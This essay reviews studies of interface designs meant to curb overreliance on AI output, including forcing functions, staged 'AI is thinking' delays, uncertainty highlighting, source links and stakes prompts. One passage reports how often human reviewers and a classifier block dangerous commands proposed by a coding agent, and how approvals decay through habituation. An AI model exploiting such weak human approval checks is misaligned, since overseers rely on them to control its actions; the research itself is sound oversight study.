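| Pause after the answer | The summary appears at once, but the "sign" button does nothing for ten seconds | The signer can compare the summary with the contract |
| Required first answer | The signer has to enter the notice period before seeing the summary | The signer has an answer of their own to compare |
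| Confirmation step | The signer has to click "Yes, I have checked this" | The signer may remember to check |

### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies these "cognitive forcing functions" to AI-assisted decisions. A cognitive forcing function requires people to take a mental step, such as giving their own answer, before they see or accept an AI's output. The paper also uses the term for designs that only encourage such a step.

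In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs. In one, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they made their own decision first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed "AI is processing the image". The table shows the average results for each type of design.

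| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant removed the ingredient it suggested | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: participant got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient to remove. But the designs did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's entire suggestion when it was wrong, and participants still did worse on these questions than people with no AI.

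The forcing designs did not improve overall performance either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people got the whole decision right about 41% of the time with a forcing design and 46% with an ordinary one. The added friction may make people doubt good advice as well as bad.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting. The designs could also have worked for different reasons. Some people with the button may never have clicked it, avoiding the AI's mistakes without checking anything. People who waited may have used the time to form their own view, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the AI was struggling, like the participants who doubted slow algorithms in the studies by Efendić and colleagues.

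Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences weren't significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between usability and effectiveness. But people might also have trusted the AI less because they noticed its mistakes.

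Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively. The researchers analysed the two groups separately and did not report a test of whether one gained more than the other, so the evidence of unequal benefit is suggestive at best.

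Forcing interventions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three such interventions failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Asking questions about an AI's plan

AI tools now often show users a plan before or alongside a finished draft. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported an experiment on forcing functions for such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

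One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both sets of questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted failing to identify a planted error as overreliance.

People who answered the question about assumptions overrelied significantly less than those who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't show that either question was better than a plain button.

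The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group, reversing their order in the raw data. It also makes tasks with planted errors look easier than those without, another reversal of the raw data. Coding right answers as wrong in the model would explain both reversals. If that happened, the assumptions question did best in both analyses, but the paper reports conflicting test results on whether it beat the control.

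Participants rated the two sets of questions as more helpful together than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore choose the longest set of questions for no benefit.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. The questions often sent participants back to the source material, even if they had barely looked at it before. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, this participant noticed that the AI seemed to have written as if it had information that the source did not contain. The sample is small, but it shows friction leading people to compare output with a source.

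### Contributing first or merely waiting

Requiring users to answer first also delays the AI's help, so the effect could come from the delay. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Thinks First?*, in which 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week using four source summaries.

One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third group's chatbot began as a tutor and would write text only after the participant had stated a position and argued for it. The fourth group also began with the tutor, but each participant's chatbot became able to write text after the same amount of time as it had for someone in the third group, regardless of what the participant had written.

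Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four of the passages were flawed. People who had first been required to contribute judged the passages faster than either of the other chatbot groups and spotted flaws about as well. But they had spent longer writing than people with the ordinary chatbot, so the total time for those two groups did not differ significantly.

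In terms of Lijo's rule, developing an argument from the sources may have made errors quicker to find. Participants could have used the time saved to catch more errors, but they finished sooner instead. They might also have hurried because they had already spent longer on the essay.

The comparison with waiting has some flaws. Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 60 of its 94 members got the full chatbot before submitting their essays. A software fault kept 14 of the other 34 from getting it. The passages were also new to everyone, so the results don't show how carefully people checked the text the chatbot had written for their own essays. People who had to contribute first did have less of that text to check, since copied AI text made up 27% of their average essay, compared with 47% for people using the ordinary chatbot.

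### A delay before the answer and a delay after it

A ten-second delay after an answer appears gives the user time to find fault with it, but the same delay beforehand may suggest that the AI is working hard, which could raise trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried both. Participants answered 30 two-option school science questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time.

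If a participant's trust was below 5, the interface showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's next answer. The AI did no extra thinking in that time, but the researchers hoped this would make people less inclined to dismiss good advice. If trust was above 8, the interface showed the next answer at once, asked the participant to consider it carefully, and blocked the final choice for ten seconds. There were four groups of 30 people. One got only the thinking message, one only the blocked choice, one both, and one neither.

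The wait after the answer reduced overreliance and improved final decisions. The message before the answer did not make people reject good advice less often. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that a pause makes people rely on answers more, although Tan and colleagues found that it can make answers seem more thoughtful. The message that the AI was thinking may not have impressed people who had just seen it make mistakes.

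We can't attribute the difference to timing alone, because the two delays came with different messages and applied to people with different levels of trust. To isolate timing, researchers would need to use the same delay and message for everyone, placing them before the answer for some people and after it for others.

A pause before an answer is also more useful when people have something to do while they wait. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study could examine the meal during the pause, but those in Srinivasan and Thomason's study had already answered the question. Someone signing a contract could read it while waiting for a summary, but can't check the summary until it appears.

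### Whether a staged delay is deceptive

Srinivasan and Thomason's thinking message was false, and so was Buçinca and colleagues' message about processing an image.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* cites an experiment in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. If the pause is staged, however, the message makes the system less transparent because it gives users a false idea of what the system is doing.

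A staged delay before an answer is deceptive if it relies on making people think the AI has done more work. The delay doesn't make the answer more accurate, so anyone who trusts the answer more because of it has been misled. This might help someone who had trusted the AI too little, but it would harm someone whose trust was about right. Staged delays also make real ones less informative, because users can't tell whether a slow answer reflects longer reasoning.

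Removing the message may not be enough, because some participants in Tan and colleagues' study took a pause as a sign of thinking even when no message appeared.

A delay after the answer gives users the same time to check it whether or not they know that the designer added the delay on purpose. For example, the interface can display, "You can sign after ten seconds. Please compare the notice period with the contract."

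Srinivasan and Thomason say they don't condone manipulating users by misrepresenting an AI's beliefs, and encourage designers to disclose that a system tracks trust. A false thinking message seems unlikely to meet a similar standard of honesty about what the AI is doing.

If the proportional-effort hypothesis is right, a company could also increase checking by pretending that its AI is slow. There is no good evidence that this would work, and it could backfire if the apparent effort made people trust the output more.

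### Lost time, workarounds and follow-up questions

Friction can take more time than the AI saves. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs under eight conditions. They used an ordinary chatbot in one, no AI in another, and a chatbot with added friction in the other six. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and another hid each answer unless the user held down four keys at once.

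Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The slowest version, which required long prompts, added 3.4 minutes. All six versions took longer on average than writing without AI and increased workload and frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot. Participants also felt the writing was more their own and, with most versions, remembered it better. But the topics required no factual research, and Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors.

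Some participants met the requirements without doing the thinking the designers wanted. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests. Another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. A signer could get past a required first answer just as easily by entering any number as the notice period.

Friction could also discourage follow-up questions, some of which might expose an error. In *Worth the Wait*, slower streaming made visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question. But several of Chen and Gero's designs had the opposite effect. When each answer was only one sentence long, people sent 6.0 messages on average, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot, partly because each short answer gave them less.

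Su and colleagues also found that participants wrote more prompts when they had to contribute first, an average of 7.7 compared with 5.4 in the time-matched group and 3.4 with the ordinary chatbot. However, researchers paid the participants in both experiments to finish a task, while visitors to a public website can leave.

### Getting used to the obstacle

A confirmation step may become less effective as users see it repeatedly. Security researchers call this habituation and have studied it with computer warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better.

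People don't ignore all warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. For warnings about malware and phishing, they continued past only about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent asked by default for approval before every file change and every command it ran on the command line. Some developers turned the checks off to avoid the interruptions.

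Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The automated classifier that decides on requests in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

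The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may reflect habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

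Still, its usage data suggest that many people would rather stop the requests than keep clicking through them. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about command-line commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

Users were much more willing to object to the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because they found an error. But approving a plan probably seems more like a real decision than approving the latest of a hundred requests to run a command.

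### The same pause for everything

Even if people never got used to it, a pause on every output would take as much time from a casual reader as from someone about to sign a contract. Suppose someone receives 100 AI summaries, 95 for casual use and five for contracts they are about to sign. As in Lijo's example, 10% of the summaries contain an error, which takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair. An error they miss wastes 20 minutes in a casual summary and 600 minutes in a contract summary.

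A one-minute pause on every summary takes 100 minutes in total. If the person spends every pause checking, they find 18% of the errors and save about 71 minutes, a net loss of 29 minutes. If they instead check only the five important summaries, spending about 12 minutes on each, they use 62 minutes and save 270.

The pause would save at least as much time as it takes if eight or more of the 100 summaries were for signing, but checking only the important ones would still save far more. The calculation also assumes that the person uses each pause to look for errors. Someone who just waits for the button to become active loses 100 minutes for no benefit.

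Giving everyone the same pause could still lead some people to check more than others, if it made them consider whether the output mattered. Someone casually reading a contract summary might continue after a few seconds, while someone about to sign the contract might open it to check. Buçinca, Ghosh, Su, Srinivasan and their colleagues did not vary how serious an error would be, so their experiments can't show whether friction has this effect. Testing it would require giving people the same summaries, with and without a pause, at both low and high stakes.

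Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. This would reduce lost time and perhaps habituation, but the system would have to recognise those cases before the user accepts the output.

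## Interfaces that point users to doubtful or consequential parts

Some designers try to direct users to the outputs, or parts of an output, that most need checking, instead of making them pause on every output. Such a design can change how likely users think an error is, how long an error takes to find, or how serious they think its consequences would be.

### Telling users that AI makes mistakes

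The simplest design is a permanent notice. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, each fitting two possible diagnoses. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% with it.

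This is only weak evidence that notices don't work. The students rarely followed the advice even without the notice, so the notice could do little to make them more careful. The cases were also so ambiguous that changing a diagnosis wasn't clearly a mistake, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone looked anything up.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a reminder to verify AI advice helped on one of two tasks. The 400 participants were given two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and two questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with the reminder. Of the three designs tested, only the reminder significantly improved how well people distinguished good advice from bad on the logic questions.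 None of the designs did so on the jar questions.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that were hard to look up, so participants could respond to the reminder only by thinking again. Bo and colleagues also suggest that such reminders may work best for new users or in short interactions.

Knowing more about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who got suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the harm.

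A general notice doesn't help users choose what to check. At best, it raises their estimate of the error rate equally for every output, including the many that are fine.

### Describing where an AI tends to fail

A more specific warning could tell a signer that the AI often misses renewal clauses. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings on 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Participants looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the AI plus descriptions of its weak points.

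The AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one set of five difficult items and 20% of another. When a difficult item appeared, participants in the last group saw a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

On the review and bird tasks, people with the descriptions did better than people working alone. But they did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without descriptions. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy in only one of the six groups of difficult items, a pair of similar woodpeckers. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as showing better error verification in all three tasks, which is more than its results support. Each group had only about 25 people, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

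Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people need to know what to do about a likely error as well as where it is. Once participants knew to look, they could tell the two woodpeckers apart, but they had no comparable way to tell whether a hotel review was fake. Each review had only two possible answers, though, so when the AI was right 20% of the time, reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Participants who saw the description still did not do significantly better on these reviews than those who didn't.

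A signer is in a better position than either group because they can consult the contract. If warned about renewal clauses, they know what to search for, and searching for "renew" might take less than a minute.

### Highlighting uncertain passages

Highlighting can direct users to a doubtful word or number within an answer. The strongest evidence that it can increase checking comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

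In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on easy comparisons people were about equally accurate with either tool. On a comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI. The tools differed in much more than speed, so the result doesn't show that people checked less because the AI was fast.

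In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool. For some of them, the tool showed in red any number the model had given a probability of 50% or less when writing it. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked more certain numbers in green.

The researchers logged follow-up queries, so they could see where the improvement came from. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, only 2 of 19 without colour highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. Highlighting therefore added checks mostly when the answer was wrong.

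The experiment made errors unusually easy to find and correct. The researchers set up the hard comparison to produce errors that the tool would usually mark. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in that comparison, so asking again would probably return the right figures. In ordinary use, an AI may confidently give a wrong number and may repeat it when asked again.

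Other experiments are less encouraging. Bo and colleagues found that highlighting made people follow bad advice less often on the logic questions, but it also tended to make them follow good advice less often. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw uncertain words in red agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty scores. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 US adults, found that highlighting lowered trust in an answer whether the highlighting showed high or low confidence. Colour may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong without making them weigh how confident it was.

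Highlighting a model's low-probability words can mislead users, partly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. In a contract, a model may give "expires" a low probability because "ends" would fit equally well, but give a wrong notice period a high one. Highlighting would then draw the signer's attention to a harmless word choice instead of the error. It also can't mark a missing clause, because there are no words to highlight.

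### What users infer when there is no flag

Users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an output is safe. Cabrera and colleagues report that when people saw descriptions on some items, they relied on the AI more for the items without one, although the paper doesn't report a significant increase for any single task. This extra reliance helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the items without descriptions, but it would be dangerous if the AI made many errors that no warning covered.

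Lijo's example can show how large the danger is. In it, 10% of drafts are wrong, and an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair. If a tool flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the sound ones, about 47% of flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the others. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes, it is worth checking a flagged draft for 20 minutes and still worth checking an unflagged one for 5. The table shows the average total time per draft, including checking, repairs and missed errors.

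| Cost of an escaped error | No flags, best check | Flags, best check of every draft | Flags, best check of flagged drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 18 minutes | 14 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 127 minutes |

A user who checks only flagged drafts does slightly better at the lower stakes than someone without flags who checks for the right amount of time, but about four times as badly at the higher stakes. A tool could therefore offer flags as the only guide for routine work, but it should tell users how many errors its flags miss before they rely on them for anything important.

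### Links that people don't open

A source link can help users find an error faster, though it doesn't mark the answer as wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations on 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI also answered the questions and got half of them wrong. Participants could open any links in its answers but were asked not to search for themselves. The study used questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants often agreed with wrong answers that came without links or explanations.

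| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened at least one only 26% of the time when they could.

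The links seem to have reassured many people who didn't open them. When the AI gave a right answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale, although they opened a link only 28% of the time. If only the people who opened links had become more confident, their confidence would have had to rise by more than three points on average. Confidence also rose when the answer was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43. Several participants wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible.

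This reassurance did not obviously lead people to accept more errors. When the AI was wrong, people who left the links closed got 24% of the questions right, compared with about 20% when there were no links. Those who opened a link got 37% right, though people chose whether to open one, so the extra accuracy may not all be due to the links. Even 37% is low, given that the linked pages were generally accurate. The links led to whole web pages, so readers still had to find the relevant fact.

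Other research suggests that people value links without examining them closely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. They gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, and the researchers report that this held even when the citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants checked citations in just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), and even hovering over a citation number to see a web address counted as checking.

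Li and Aral found that broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones. A company could prevent some of this misplaced trust by having software check, before showing a link, that it opens and that the page contains the relevant figure.

A link to accurate information may not stop users from relying on a wrong answer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, but Moffatt relied on the answer and bought the tickets. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

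### Why explanations can mislead

In the same experiment on links, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. An explanation gives users reasons to believe an answer but nothing independent to check it against, because the AI wrote both. It can also make an answer seem complete. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one.

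Explanations did help when they contained a visible contradiction. The AI's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half rather than two thirds. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The highlighted paths in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues helped in a similar way, because people could see a wrong path cross a wall.

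An explanation helps people check an answer when an error would be easier to see in the explanation than in the answer itself. For example, someone signing a contract can't check the explanation "The notice period is 30 days because the contract aims for flexibility". They can check it in seconds if the explanation is "Clause 14.2 sets the notice period at 30 days" and the clause is shown beside it.

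### Tests, visible changes and missing information

Tests and comparisons can also make errors quicker to find. If an AI edits a 40-page contract and the software marks the three clauses that changed, the signer can check those three without rereading the rest. The marks also show any change the signer didn't ask for, but they don't show clauses the AI should have changed and didn't.

Automatic tests have a similar gap. A program can run hundreds of them in the time a person takes to read one page of code, but each test catches only the kind of failure somebody wrote it to catch. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left most of the hidden defects in code that had passed its test. A useful test for a tool that summarises contracts would list every clause in the contract on payment, renewal and termination, and mark those the summary doesn't mention. A link attached to a sentence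 in the summary can't reveal an omitted clause, because the summary has no sentence about that clause to link from.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence an AI has retrieved before it shows the answer. Users can trace a claim back to a scientific paper, correct what the AI searched for and generate a new answer. In one example from an earlier version, someone asked why spinach was good for gout, and a table showed that the system had recognised "gout" but not "spinach", so a user who noticed the gap would know that the search had gone wrong. The researchers observed only five people using the earlier version and six using the new one, so they can describe how people used the tool but cannot measure how many more errors it helps them catch. People could not detect missing information if they didn't already know it and the system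 had not retrieved it.

### Asking what an error would cost

A stakes prompt instead makes the user think about consequences. For example, the interface could display "Are you about to sign this contract?" just before someone accepts a contract summary. The question provides no evidence about whether the summary is right, but it could still help if people underinvest in checking partly because they don't stop to think about how the output will be used.

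The closest evidence comes from experiments that did something slightly different. Ghosh and colleagues asked a "what if" question that did not significantly reduce overreliance, but it was about the AI's plan, not about who would use the result. Marcoccia and colleagues repeated a payment rule at every question, which may have made people more cautious, but the rule also put real money at stake.

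It is also unclear whether people check some kinds of content more because they see them as risky. Blanchard and colleagues found no single study that compared higher-risk and lower-risk content. An experiment that uses only medical questions, for example, cannot show whether people were careful because the subject was medicine.

A similar approach in misinformation research is the accuracy prompt, which asks people to think about whether a headline is true before they decide what to share. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 experiments by their group, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to a control group.

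The effect of accuracy prompts may not carry over to AI output. People can often tell that a headline is dubious once they think about it, so prompting them to consider accuracy may be enough. But someone signing a contract can't tell which clause an AI summary left out just by thinking hard about the summary. A stakes prompt would have to lead them to open the contract, which takes far more effort than not sharing a headline. A stakes prompt also draws attention to consequences rather than accuracy.

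Researchers could test a stakes prompt by giving people the same AI summary, either for casual interest or for a decision that affects their pay. In each group, some people would see a question about how they will use the summary, and others would see a question of the same length about the layout. A useful stakes prompt would increase checking among people making the decision but not among casual readers. If both groups checked more, the prompt would be acting as a general reminder.

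### A tool that asks about intended use

A company could combine these ideas in one writing tool. When exporting a document, the user would mark it as private notes, a document for colleagues or a client report. The tool would export private notes without a check. For a client report, it would show every figure beside its source passage and require the user to compare the two before exporting.

Suppose a report has 12 figures, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong figure that reaches a client wastes 600 minutes. If the interface shows the source passage beside each figure, comparing the two takes 30 seconds. Checking all 12 figures then takes 6 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 144 minutes, if it catches every wrong figure. In a private brainstorm, where a wrong figure might waste 5 minutes, the same 6 minutes of checking would save only about 1 minute. If users had to find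 each passage themselves, at 4 minutes a figure, checking the client report would take 48 minutes. That would still be worthwhile, but many people with a deadline would try to avoid it.

The tool would need to make sure that users compare the figures. If it shows 12 boxes marked "matches source", users may tick them all without checking. It could instead hide the AI's figure, have the user type the one in the source passage, and then report any difference. This takes longer, but the user can't do it without looking at the source.

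Confirming that 12 figures match their sources could also give a user false confidence in the whole report. A figure may match its source but come from the wrong year, or the report may draw a conclusion that the figures don't support. Instead of using a general label such as "verified", the tool should state that the user compared 12 figures and that nobody has reviewed the conclusions or looked for omissions.

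Stakes can also change after the user has described them. Someone may honestly describe a document as private notes on Monday, then paste a paragraph from it into a client email on Thursday. This is a reason to ask about stakes at export instead of when the user starts writing, and to keep a mark on each unchecked figure for as long as it stays in the tool. The mark may disappear once the text is in another program.

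The company could have software guess the intended use instead of asking. In the example, treating a brainstorm as a client report wastes about 5 minutes, while the opposite mistake loses about 138 minutes. By those numbers, the tool should require the comparisons whenever the estimated chance that the document is for a client is more than about 3%. But most of the documents it stopped might then be harmless, and users could get into the habit of rushing through the checks. A direct question takes a few seconds and avoids this problem, as long as people answer it honestly.

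Users may have good reason not to report the stakes accurately. A consultant who would personally lose only 20 minutes from each wrong figure can expect to save about 5 minutes by spending 6 minutes on comparisons. If the client bears the rest of the loss, the consultant does better by choosing "private notes" to avoid the comparisons. A reminder of the consequences won't necessarily help, because the consultant may already know that most of them fall on someone else.

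The tool could discourage false answers by printing the user's answer on the document. A client who receives a report labelled "private notes, figures not checked" is likely to ask why. Or the company could base the requirement on something the user doesn't choose, such as whether the recipient works there. GitHub, for example, lets a software project name the people responsible for particular files and require one of them to approve any change to those files, however minor the author thinks it is. This rule works only if the project has listed the right files, and the approver may still only glance at the change.
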